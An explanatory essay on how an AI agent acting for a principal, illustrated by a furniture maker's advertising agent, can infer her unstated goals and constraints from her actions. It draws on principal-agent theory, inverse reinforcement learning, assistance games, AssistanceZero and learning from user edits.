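# Inferring a principal's hidden goals and constraints from observed behaviour

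## What the principal knows and the agent does not

An agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Lawyers act for clients, and managers act for shareholders. AI agents now place adverts, answer mail and write code for people who check on them occasionally. Such an agent works from what its principal has told it. It usually also sees some of what the principal does, such as which drafts she edits, what she deletes and how she replies to a report. It does not see the goals, budgets, rules and promises behind those acts, and it may have to infer them.

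Several fields have studied how to infer what someone wants. Economists infer a person's preferences from her choices, an approach called revealed preference. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning is the task of using observed behaviour to infer the reward a decision-maker is pursuing. Lawyers ask what an agent should reasonably have understood its principal to want.

The action trace is the record of the principal's actions, so far as the agent can see them. Her objective is what she is trying to bring about. A constraint is a limit on what she can or may do, such as a budget, a capacity or a legal duty. It is hidden if it affects her actions but the agent cannot observe it. In the simplest mathematical version, the objective is a function U that scores every possible action, the constraints define the set C of actions available to her, and she picks the action in C with the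 highest score. Different combinations of U and C can therefore produce the same action. For example, someone who never eats out may dislike restaurants or may be unable to afford them.

Suppose the owner of a small furniture workshop hands her advertising to an AI agent with the instruction "increase sales". The agent can see the advertising account, the order figures and her messages. Garden benches sell best, so it spends more on advertising them, and orders rise. The owner then deletes the bench campaign, even though it performs best. The agent moves the budget to other products and reports record orders to her, and she replies "please pause". Both actions seem to contradict her instruction, but they are sensible because the workshop can fill only 40 orders a week, a limit the agent cannot see.

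### The usual problem, turned round

Economists have written a great deal about principals and agents, but most of it assumes that the agent is the one with private information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes the two standard forms. In adverse selection, the agent knows something about itself before the deal that the principal cannot check, as a seller knows the faults of a used car. In moral hazard, the agent does something after the deal that the principal cannot watch. The paper illustrates moral hazard with a gold mine, where a good find brings the employer $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. A miner on a flat wage has no reason to work hard. If the employer instead pays him $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, he works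 hard, and her expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433. This works even though she never learns how hard he worked, because his pay depends on the find, which she can see.

Even if the furniture maker's agent wants exactly what she wants, it will keep taking more orders than she can fill, because it does not know her limit of 40. A bonus would not change that. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a clash of goals is neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. When both sides have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract that gets good conduct even from an agent with different goals. The furniture maker has a problem even though her agent shares her goal, because it lacks information that she has.

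The reversal is only partial. An advertising agent knows things that its principal does not, such as which pictures draw clicks, and it may know its own weaknesses better than she does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats the agent's superior information as a standing problem for anyone who deploys AI. The workshop case still has that problem, but it also has a second information gap, because the principal knows more than the agent about the goals and limits of the task itself.

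Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in the same position in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*. A client tells a wealth manager some of her circumstances, the manager passes on some of that to an AI system, and the system can have the least direct access to the facts on which its task depends. In a simulation built on four invented client mandates, they withheld facts from a system that otherwise optimised faithfully. When they left out the client's liabilities, two of its choices broke liquidity limits. When they left out the manager's own service terms, two broke capacity limits, which is the same failure as the furniture maker's. Because the cases are invented, the counts are no guide to how often this happens in practice.

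In economics, the theory of the informed principal studies principals who have private information. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) considers such a principal setting the rules under which her subordinates will work. If she wants to conceal her information, her choice of rules must not depend on it, yet the information may well affect which rules she prefers. Myerson addressed this dilemma with a theory of "inscrutable" selection, in which the principal's choice of rules reveals nothing about her information.

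Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, proved that, outside special cases, a principal does strictly better when the agent does not know her private information, provided that information does not directly affect his payoff. In their game, the principal proposes a contract, the agent accepts or refuses, and the two carry it out. The principal gains through a kind of trade between the types she might be. Any contract has to leave the agent willing to sign and perform. If he does not know which type he faces, those conditions need to hold only on average across the types he thinks possible. One type can then ask for slightly more than he would knowingly grant her, another concedes slightly more, and both gain because the conditions reduce their payoffs by different amounts.

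These models apply only loosely to the furniture maker. They assume an agent that has its own interests and might leave, whereas she has much less reason to hide information from an AI agent that shares her payoff. Even with such an agent, a principal's silence may be a choice, and a principal determined to hide a fact has to stop acting on it.

### Why the instruction was so short

"Increase sales" is a poor specification, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the owner should not be blamed for it. They compare people's instructions to AI systems with contracts. An ideal contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars gave up on that ideal decades ago, because the parties cannot foresee every state, cannot describe some of the states they do foresee, and would not find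 it worthwhile to write everything down. Even an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps between the reward people specify and what they value are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

An agent can cope better with a gap in its knowledge if it knows how the gap arose. A principal may leave a constraint unstated for at least four reasons.

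The owner may take the limit for granted, so it would not occur to her to add "but don't sell tables I can't build". *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a request to delete old documents to free up space. Nobody who types that means the active projects or the only copy of a file. Limits of this kind are easy to recover, since the principal will confirm them at once if asked.

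The owner may be keeping it confidential. Perhaps her best joiner has given notice, or she is negotiating to sell the business, and she does not want that in the logs of a system that an outside agency can read. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list a similar motive as one strategic reason contracts are incomplete. A party does not mention a contingency because proposing a term for it would reveal the secret. The owner would not welcome a direct question, and she may disguise what she does.

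Some limits are hard to put into words. She recognises an advert that is wrong for her workshop but could not write the rule it breaks. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) counts this inability to articulate preferences among the causes of misalignment, and compares written prompts with records of choices as ways round it. When she can't state a preference, her edits may be a better guide to it than her instructions.

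The principal may not have noticed the limit herself. The figure of 40 a week may be discoverable only by counting entries in the delivery book. She knows only that the workshop is frantic and customers are ringing up. She couldn't give a straight answer to a question about capacity, and "please pause" might be the first sign of the limit that either she or the agent has.

Kolt notes that principals sometimes leave instructions open on purpose, because they expect a trained agent to judge better when the situation arises. An agent that treated every gap in its instructions as a hidden prohibition would be nearly useless.

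### The case for inference, premise by premise

The argument that an agent should look for limits in its principal's behaviour runs as follows.

1. A principal's instructions are incomplete.
2. The missing parts include limits that the agent cannot observe.
3. The agent cannot ask the principal about everything.
4. The principal's actions depend on those limits.
5. So her actions carry information about them.

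Most people accept that instructions are incomplete, but a critic can argue that this is harmless because shared norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the best example. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A human mover on the same terms walks round the vase, although her contract never mentions it, because law and custom add an implied term to it. Perhaps an AI agent that had read enough would do the same, and would not need to study its principal.

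Norms fill many gaps, but only with what holds for everybody, so they can supply "don't break the customer's things" but not a specific figure such as 40. When an instruction has several reasonable readings, norms often don't settle which one is meant. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026) tested this on a small scale. Two agents that search the web and write cited reports, one running on an OpenAI model and the other on an Anthropic model, each compared the five-year prospects of Microsoft and Alphabet. One version of the prompt included a sentence asking for special attention to long-term growth potential, another asked the same for long-term resilience, and a third stated no priority. Each agent ran each version six times, for 36 runs in all.

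Of the 24 reports written under a priority, 21 focused on it, but the agents used different criteria to judge which company did better on it. Six of the growth reports said which company had the stronger growth prospects. The four from the OpenAI agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and chose Microsoft, while the two from the Anthropic agent went by the pace of growth and chose Alphabet. All nine resilience reports that named a winner chose Microsoft, but the OpenAI agent cited its lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles and the Anthropic agent cited its credit ratings. Neither agent asked what the priority meant in any of the 36 runs.

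The study covers one task on one day, and the split over growth rests on six reports. The agents also differed in their tools and settings, so the study cannot establish that the models caused the difference. Sharma and Suchdev did not ask any users which criterion they had in mind, so the study also cannot show that a report was wrong for anyone. It does show that agents accepted and acted on a plain English request that left the deciding criterion unstated. "Increase sales" is similarly incomplete, because it does not specify whether to increase units, revenue or profit, or whether to do so this month or over the life of the business.

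The second premise requires that some of the principal's constraints be hidden from the agent, not just that the instructions be incomplete. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing constraints in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 fully specified computer tasks and made versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or absent. They then ran five models in four software frameworks, for a total of 20,160 runs, and marked every run against the full specification, including rules the agent had not received. Completion fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but by only 2.1 points when the constraints were unclear. Compliance with the constraints, however, fell by 73.0 points when they were unclear.

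Some of that drop is built in, since an agent can't be expected to obey a rule it has never seen, and the test environments contained restricted tools that it could use by accident. The two numbers are worth comparing because the failures differ. An agent that lacks the goal tends to get stuck, and somebody notices, whereas one that lacks a constraint finishes the job but breaks the rule, like the advertising agent that delivers record orders. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses a similar measure for research agents. It scores the answers to a trimmed query and the full query, both against the full query, and averages the difference. Both designs judge the agent by what the user needed, including what she left out of her request.

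Searching harder or having wider access would let an agent find some of a principal's unstated limits, but not all of them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter designed 205 scenarios in which the agent could always discover the unstated requirement by exploring the environment, and the best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of them. That figure is a poor basis for pessimism, because they discarded any scenario that all their trial models passed, and stronger models have appeared since. It is reasonable to expect agents to get much better at finding discoverable requirements. If the furniture maker's delivery book were a shared spreadsheet, a good agent would read it and solve the puzzle. But her talks with a buyer are not in any folder she has shared, and a limit she has not noticed is not written down as a limit anywhere. Principals also have privacy reasons not to grant wider access.

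Asking the principal is often the right choice when the question takes little effort to answer. Kolt writes that the law requires human agents to seek clarification in some circumstances, though he adds that doing so takes the principal's time and undercuts the purpose of delegating. The third premise still holds, because an agent has to suspect a gap before it can ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimated that if each of the agents' own clarification requests had led to full information, the agents would have finished much of the work they left incomplete but still committed most of the constraint violations. An agent that asked better questions would do better, but it would need some hint of where the trouble lay, such as the owner's deletion of her best campaign.

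Myerson's dilemma threatens the fourth premise. If concealing a secret requires the principal to make choices that don't depend on it, then an agent can learn nothing about a well-concealed secret from those choices. Inference would fail in confidential cases, where an agent might need it most. But concealing a secret this completely harms the principal's own interests, especially when the secret is a hard limit. To hide her capacity perfectly, the furniture maker would have to let the bench campaign run, as an owner with an empty workshop would, and let unfilled orders pile up. Most people in her place will delete the campaign without saying why, which gives the agent some evidence of the limit.

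The premise has a simpler and more serious problem, which is that a limit affects behaviour only when it binds. While orders stand at 25 a week, an owner who can fill 40 behaves exactly like one who can fill 400, so an observer cannot tell them apart. In the notation above, if the action the principal would choose without limits already lies in C, removing the limits does not change her choice. The premise therefore holds for limits that she has run into or can see coming, and a trace that shows no sign of limits is weak evidence that she has none.

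An action carries information about a limit if the action is more likely when the limit exists than when it does not. A business owner who is out of capacity is more likely to answer record orders with "please pause" than one with spare capacity, so an agent that reads this reply should think a capacity limit more likely than it did before. It should not yet be certain, because the owner may have other reasons for what she does. She might delete an advert for benches, for example, because they lose money, because the photograph annoyed her, or because a rival threatened to sue over the design.

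The common law already requires this of human agents. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American agency law on which Kolt draws, the agent interprets the principal's language, or assesses her conduct or the situation she has placed the agent in, and reasonably infers what she wants done. A human advertising manager who responded to "please pause" by doubling the budget for dining tables could not defend himself by citing the instruction to "increase sales".

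## How an observed action becomes evidence about a goal

To draw a conclusion about the woman who deleted the campaign, the furniture maker's agent needs a list of hypotheses about what she wants and a prior probability for each. It also needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how likely each action is, given her goals, beliefs and constraints. The agent can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the deletion should shift its probabilities.

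Suppose the agent considers three hypotheses. The owner may want as many sales as she can get, which is the literal reading of her instruction. She may want growth but have a workshop that cannot make any more. Or she may dislike the bench line and want to sell other things. Before the deletion, the agent gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An owner who wanted unlimited growth would delete her best campaign only by mistake or on a whim, so the agent puts the chance of that at 0.05. It puts the chance at 0.4 for an owner at capacity and for one who dislikes benches, and no higher because either has other options, such as cutting the bench budget or raising the price.

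The agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each prior by the chance of the deletion under that hypothesis, then dividing each product by their total (here 0.19) so that the results sum to 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of deleting | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited growth | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Growth under a capacity limit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Dislike of the bench line | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

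The probability of the literal reading, unlimited growth, falls from 0.6 to about 0.16, because the deletion was eight times as likely under either the capacity limit or the dislike. It was equally likely under those two, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change. A second, independent deletion with the same chances would push unlimited growth down to 0.02 and leave the other two at 0.49 each. Telling a constraint from a preference takes evidence that is more likely under one than under the other.

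These numbers are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. An agent that began 90% sure of the literal reading, with 5% on each of the other two, would still be 53% sure of it after the deletion. The answer also depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. If the real explanation is that a competitor has threatened to sue over the bench design, Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability among the three wrong hypotheses.

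### Where the chance of an action comes from

The agent needs some principled way to arrive at a figure like 0.05. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which people tend to pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The value of an action is how well it serves the goal, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose an owner who wants unlimited growth can only keep the bench campaign or delete it, and keeping it is worth 3 points more. With β at 1, she deletes it with probability 0.047, roughly the figure used above. The probability is 0.18 with β at 0.5 and 0.0025 with β at 2.

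At β = 0 the owner chooses at random whatever her goal, so the agent's posterior after watching her equals its prior. In the limit of infinite β she always takes the best option, so one deletion would rule out unlimited growth as her goal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that each observation then requires the reward function to score the option she chose at least as high as every option she passed over. They also give a reason for using the Boltzmann distribution, which is that it adds the least further assumption when all one knows about a person is that her choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best.

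Setting β very high can make a goal harder to infer, even when the principal is competent. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated navigation task in which a robot watched a demonstration and then acted on what it had learned. The robot did best when it assumed a middling degree of rationality. It learned nothing when it assumed nearly random behaviour. When it assumed near-perfect rationality, many goals led to the same predicted path, so the demonstrator had no way to show which one she had.

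### Inverse reinforcement learning

Most actions matter partly for what they lead to. An owner who deletes a bench campaign in March may be clearing the workshop for garden tables in April. Inverse reinforcement learning handles behaviour that unfolds over time. As Arora and Doshi (2018) note in a survey of the field, it also spares people from specifying a reward function by hand.

The method assumes the person follows a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and looks for a reward function under which that policy would be the best or nearly the best. Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, so the agent has to find only a few weights. For the workshop, the features might be orders taken, orders delivered late and the share of benches in the mix. For any candidate weights, the agent can work out how an owner with those weights would have behaved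 over the season and compare that with what the actual owner did.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three ways to infer a reward function from behaviour. Two apply when the observer knows the whole policy, and the third applies when the observer has only a finite number of recorded runs. All three face a problem the paper calls degeneracy, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything is one of them, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell picked the reward function that separates the observed policy from its alternatives by the widest margin, but that function may not be the person's own. Later methods combine a prior with the Boltzmann model and keep a probability for every candidate, as in the table above.

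Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in using inverse reinforcement learning to build an assistant. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that she wants coffee, but if it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. An easy fix is to give the robot the objective of getting her what she wants. The more serious fault is that the method assumes the person acts efficiently, as she would with nobody watching. Making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

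### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the situation as a game between a person and a robot, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which is now more commonly called an assistance game. At the start, a parameter θ that describes what the person wants is drawn at random. Both players know how likely each value was beforehand, but only the person sees the value drawn. At every step, both observe the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The rules don't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but they have reason to do so because both receive more reward when the robot knows more about θ.

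A small example shows how this changes the person's behaviour. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Acting for herself alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act this way would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, take the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the best solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person acting for herself alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

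Even when the robot expects to see an expert doing the task as usual, the person demonstrating it does better by departing from expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in simulation with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator who moved through several areas of high reward taught the robot more than one who went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there.

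The robot also behaves differently in an assistance game. In inverse reinforcement learning it only observes and estimates, but here its own actions affect what it will find out. It may therefore ask a question, try something low-stakes and see how the person reacts, or hold back from a step that would be harmful under one of the remaining hypotheses. The furniture maker's agent might run benches at a tenth of the old budget for two days before spending any more on other products. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best joint strategy depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities over θ, so the robot can discard the rest of the history once it has updated those probabilities.

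Finding that strategy is hard, because the players have to plan over everything the robot might come to believe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person already knows everything to cut the computation by an exponential factor, and its method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. Two of the game's assumptions are bigger problems for the workshop. The optimal pair of strategies assumes that someone could program both players in advance, but nobody programs the owner. The game also assumes that the person knows θ, but an owner who has not yet noticed that she can fill only 40 orders a week does not know all of her θ.

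### One formula for corrections, comparisons and switching off

A principal rarely gives demonstrations. More often she picks between two drafts, changes a plan or shuts something down. Jeon and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann formula covers all of these, provided the agent decides which options she was choosing from and how to translate each option into a course of action. The translation is necessary because the agent can score a course of action but not the press of a button. They call this translation a grounding, and any behaviour that fits the pattern a reward-rational choice. The table applies the scheme to the workshop and gives the lesson from each choice when β is very high. At lower values, each lesson is only a tendency.

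| What the owner does | Options the agent assumes she had | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two draft plans | The two plans | Her pick scores at least as high as the other |
| Runs a campaign herself | Every campaign she could have run | Hers scores at least as high as all of them |
| Corrects the agent's plan | Every correction she could have made | The plan as corrected scores at least as high as under any other correction |
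| Switches the agent off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Stopping now scores at least as high as letting the plan run on |

An agent can learn from being switched off if it recognises that its owner could have done nothing instead. Had she done nothing, the agent would have carried out its plan. By switching it off, she chose to have the same plan up to that moment, followed by no activity. This suggests that she preferred stopping to letting the plan continue. The agent should therefore lower its estimate of how good the plan is, so that it doesn't start the same thing again next week.

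Corrections need a more complex grounding. When a person pushes a robot's arm aside at one point, Jeon and colleagues spread the change smoothly over the rest of the movement and treat the whole altered path as the thing she chose. A different grounding would lead to a different inference about her goal. An agent that sees one bench advert removed likewise has to decide whether the choice was about that advert, that product or that week.

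If the signals are independent given the goal, the agent can combine a demonstration in March, a correction in May and a shutdown in June by multiplying their probabilities. The owner's choice of signal, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice, can also be informative. If the owner switches the agent off instead of correcting it, that suggests a correction would not have been enough. The choice is informative only if the owner knew how to make a correction.

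That condition applies to the whole scheme, because the agent usually guesses the list of options. Suppose the agent thinks the owner is equally likely to want to sell fewer benches or to sell none. If she wants to sell fewer, halving the advertising budget is worth 2 points, deleting the campaign 1, and leaving it alone 0. If she wants to sell none, deleting is worth 2, halving 1, and leaving it alone 0. She deletes the campaign, and β is 1. If the agent assumes she could only leave the campaign alone or delete it, it becomes 55% confident that she wants to sell no benches. If it assumes she could also have halved the budget, its confidence rises to 73%, because she seems to have turned down the milder option. But if the advertising software hides the budget control in a menu she has never opened, 55% is the right answer, and an agent that reaches 73% has wrongly assumed that she considered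 halving the budget and rejected it.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because it is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, fuller packet beside it will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. They then simulated people and robots in small grid worlds, gave them different lists of options, and measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong list.

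Many of the errors did no harm because the robot's beliefs changed too little to affect what it did. The worst cases combined two mistakes. The robot's list included a better option that the person could not take, and it omitted options that she could. Her choice could then be the worst on the list, leading the robot to conclude that she wanted the opposite of what she actually wanted. The average loss in this group was 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. When the list included all of her options plus a better one that she could not take, the average loss was 0.23.

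Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list of options, which makes the disastrous combination less likely. But a longer list also contains more good options that, because of hidden constraints, were not available to the principal. The agent may then wrongly infer that she didn't want those options. A more dependable safeguard, which Freedman and colleagues also mention, is for the agent to check the list with the principal when her choice looks strange.

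### AssistanceZero

For years researchers solved assistance games only for tiny problems, with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger one, a version of the block-building game Minecraft in which a person wants to build a particular house and an assistant helps without seeing the design. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell can hold one of ten block types, counting air, which allows more than 10^400 possible houses. The shared reward is +1 for every block placed or broken that brings the structure closer to the design, and −1 for every one that takes it further away.

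The assistant infers the person's goal from what she does with blocks. If she lays out a rectangle on the ground, she probably wants a foundation there, and the assistant digs it out. If the assistant builds the walls too high and she breaks one block from the top row, it infers that the whole wall is too high and removes the rest of that row. She hasn't told it the height, and she could have broken the block because she wanted a gap there. The assistant can generalise because it has trained on many houses, and few of them have walls with one block missing.

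A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. It had to learn to guess the design and act on its guesses at the same time, from a reward that also depended on the person's moves. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, it contributed only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero predicts the person's goal and actions separately from choosing the assistant's moves. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and a way to determine who has won, but an assistant isn't given the person's next action or the value of a move to her. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network with four outputs. As in AlphaZero, one proposes the assistant's moves and another estimates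 how well things will go from the current position. The other two predict the person's next action and the type of block she wants in each cell, and the search uses these predictions in place of the missing information. Predicting cell by cell also means the assistant doesn't have to list 10^400 possible houses one at a time.

Working with a simulated builder that imitated human players, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. It cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158, and the pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the builder alone. Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more realistic simulated builder to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, a method also used early in the training of coding and chat assistants. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, while the other two built 2% to 3%.

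Sixteen people also tested AssistanceZero. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the better of the two imitators, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The imitator was a weak baseline because its human examples came from only nine recorded sessions. The study still shows that an agent can infer a complicated goal from ordinary actions well enough for people to notice the benefit.

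The behaviour model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated people. Two of these simply pursued reward, and one of those two approximated the Boltzmann model. Both predicted real players' actions badly, and after three minutes they had built about 80% of a house, compared with 25% for real people. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other simulated people. The best assistants came from simulated people that combined planning with imitation of recorded play. The Boltzmann formula is convenient and easy to reason about, but an agent that has records of its principal's behaviour should fit its model to those records.

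The furniture maker's agent would have a harder job. Minecraft players saw their design as a transparent blueprint and faced no private budget or legal duty, so the assistant had only a goal to infer. Her goals also do not divide into cells as a blueprint does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) says that existing solvers for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals expressed in ordinary language. In the paper's own agent, a language model proposes a handful of hypotheses about what the user intends, then scores how well each fits the conversation so far. These scores take the place of the products in the table at the start of this section. The paper prefers verbal scores to the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, because typos and length can affect those probabilities.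 The agent can drop or add a hypothesis after each new message, so it can still consider an explanation missing from the original list, such as the threatened lawsuit, if the language model proposes it.

### Acting to get things done, and acting to teach

The paperclip maker made one of each because a robot was watching, but principals do most of what an agent sees for their own reasons. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to inform the observer. The same action can give the observer different amounts of information about her goal in the two cases.

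In one example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and it sees a person take the pavement. If the grass is also allowed, a literal person, who isn't trying to teach the robot anything, is equally likely to take either route. A robot that started at even odds should therefore put the chance that the grass is forbidden at two thirds. A person who was teaching would have walked on the grass if it was allowed, so a robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain that it is forbidden. If she was only walking home, the robot should have stayed at two thirds.

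The furniture maker's agent could make the same mistake if she posted an advert for dining tables herself. If she posted it to sell tables, it is only weak evidence about whether she wants to sell chairs. An agent that took the advert as a lesson in what to advertise would infer from the missing chairs that she didn't want to sell them, and would stop advertising them.

Mistaking a teacher for a literal person wastes information, while mistaking a literal person for a teacher invents it. Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake leaves the pair worse off, in any game where both sides share a payoff. They ranked the four pairings from best to worst:

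1. a teaching person with a robot that expects teaching
2. a teaching person with a robot that expects literal behaviour
3. a literal person with a robot that expects literal behaviour
4. a literal person with a robot that expects teaching

The proof has three steps. When the person teaches, the robot can't do better than to expect teaching, so pairing 1 does at least as well as pairing 2. A person who teaches a literal-minded robot does, by definition, at least as well as she would by ignoring it, so pairing 2 does at least as well as pairing 3. When the person is literal, the robot can't do better than to expect literal behaviour, so pairing 3 does at least as well as pairing 4.

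Milli and Dragan then checked the ranking on data from 60 people, who moved through a grid in which tiles of each colour might be safe or might lose them points. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their path, and earned a bonus for how well the learner did. In both groups, the robot that expected literal behaviour inferred the safe colours at least as accurately as the robot that expected teaching. Part of the reason is that people teach unevenly, and the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of those in the teaching group. This explained only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

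Milli and Dragan showed that one model can predict people's actions better than another and still be worse for inferring their goals. Inference depends on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under the others, and a model can closely match how often people take each action overall while getting those ratios wrong.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the robot that expects teaching. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. One target shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot initially gives that shape a probability of 0.2. She puts a block at the side. For a robot that expects literal behaviour, this move is certain under her goal and has an even chance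 under the other, so the robot raises the probability to one third. That is still below a half, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have added one at the side, with the same result. No move gets her the shape she wants, however rational this robot believes her to be.

A robot that expects the person to teach it can also learn from what she did not do. If she had wanted the mixed shape, she could have shown this immediately by putting her block on top. She did not, so the robot concludes that she wants both blocks at the side and completes her shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result whenever every goal has its own signalling action and the person loses nothing by signalling. They argue that even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate, the robot responds more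 strongly to her actions, which gives her more control over it.

That advantage depends on the person knowing what her actions will signal. Lazarski and Fisac worked out their example mathematically and did not test it with people. Milli and Dragan's participants were trying to teach and still did no better with a robot that expected them to teach. The owner can also write a message when her clicks don't convey what she wants, which the block builder could not do. For an agent that mostly sees its principal running her business, reading her clicks and deletions literally is the safer default. She writes her messages to the agent to be understood, so it makes sense to ask why she chose those words over others.

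## What edits and deletions reveal

An agent can learn more from an edit than from most of what its principal does, because an edit shows both what the agent offered and what she put in its place. In symbols, an edit is a triple (x, y, y′), where x is the context, including any request she made, y is the agent's draft, and y′ is her revision. If she leaves the draft alone, y′ equals y, which *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) calls an empty edit.

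Suppose the furniture maker asks for a bench advert. The agent drafts "Solid oak garden benches, delivered within a week", and she changes the ending to "made to order". She may think the new phrase sounds better, or the workshop may be too far behind to deliver in a week. The agent can see from the edit which words she objected to, but it still has to work out why.

### Three readings of a revision

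Misra and colleagues ask how to train a language model on a log of edits. An agent can read each edit in three ways, and each leads to a different training method.

1. The revision is a model answer. Training looks for the model π that maximises the average of log π(y′ | x), where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model writes y′ in context x.
2. The revision is better than the draft, though perhaps still not what the principal wants. Training maximises the average of log σ( κ log [π(y′ | x) ÷ π₀(y′ | x)] − κ log [π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)] ). Here π₀ is the model before training, κ is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula rewards a model for raising the probability of revisions by a larger factor than the probability of drafts. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
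3. The size of the edit is a cost, c = Δ(y, y′). Misra and colleagues measure it by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Training first fits a function f that predicts the cost of a draft, by minimising the average of (f(x, y) − c)². It then minimises the average of f(x, y) + κ log [π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)], which favours drafts that need few changes but keeps the model close to π₀. In their theoretical analysis, f gives way to the most pessimistic estimate that still fits the log.

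To analyse these methods, Misra and colleagues need a behaviour model. They use what they call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) ÷ q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) ÷ π\*(y | x)

In this equation, q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the principal turns y into y′, and π\* is the ideal model, which best balances low edit cost and closeness to π₀. If π\* is four times as likely to write "made to order" as "delivered within a week", the owner should be four times as likely to change the second phrase into the first as to do the reverse. Misra and colleagues also assume that she turns any draft into the ideal text with at least some probability γ.

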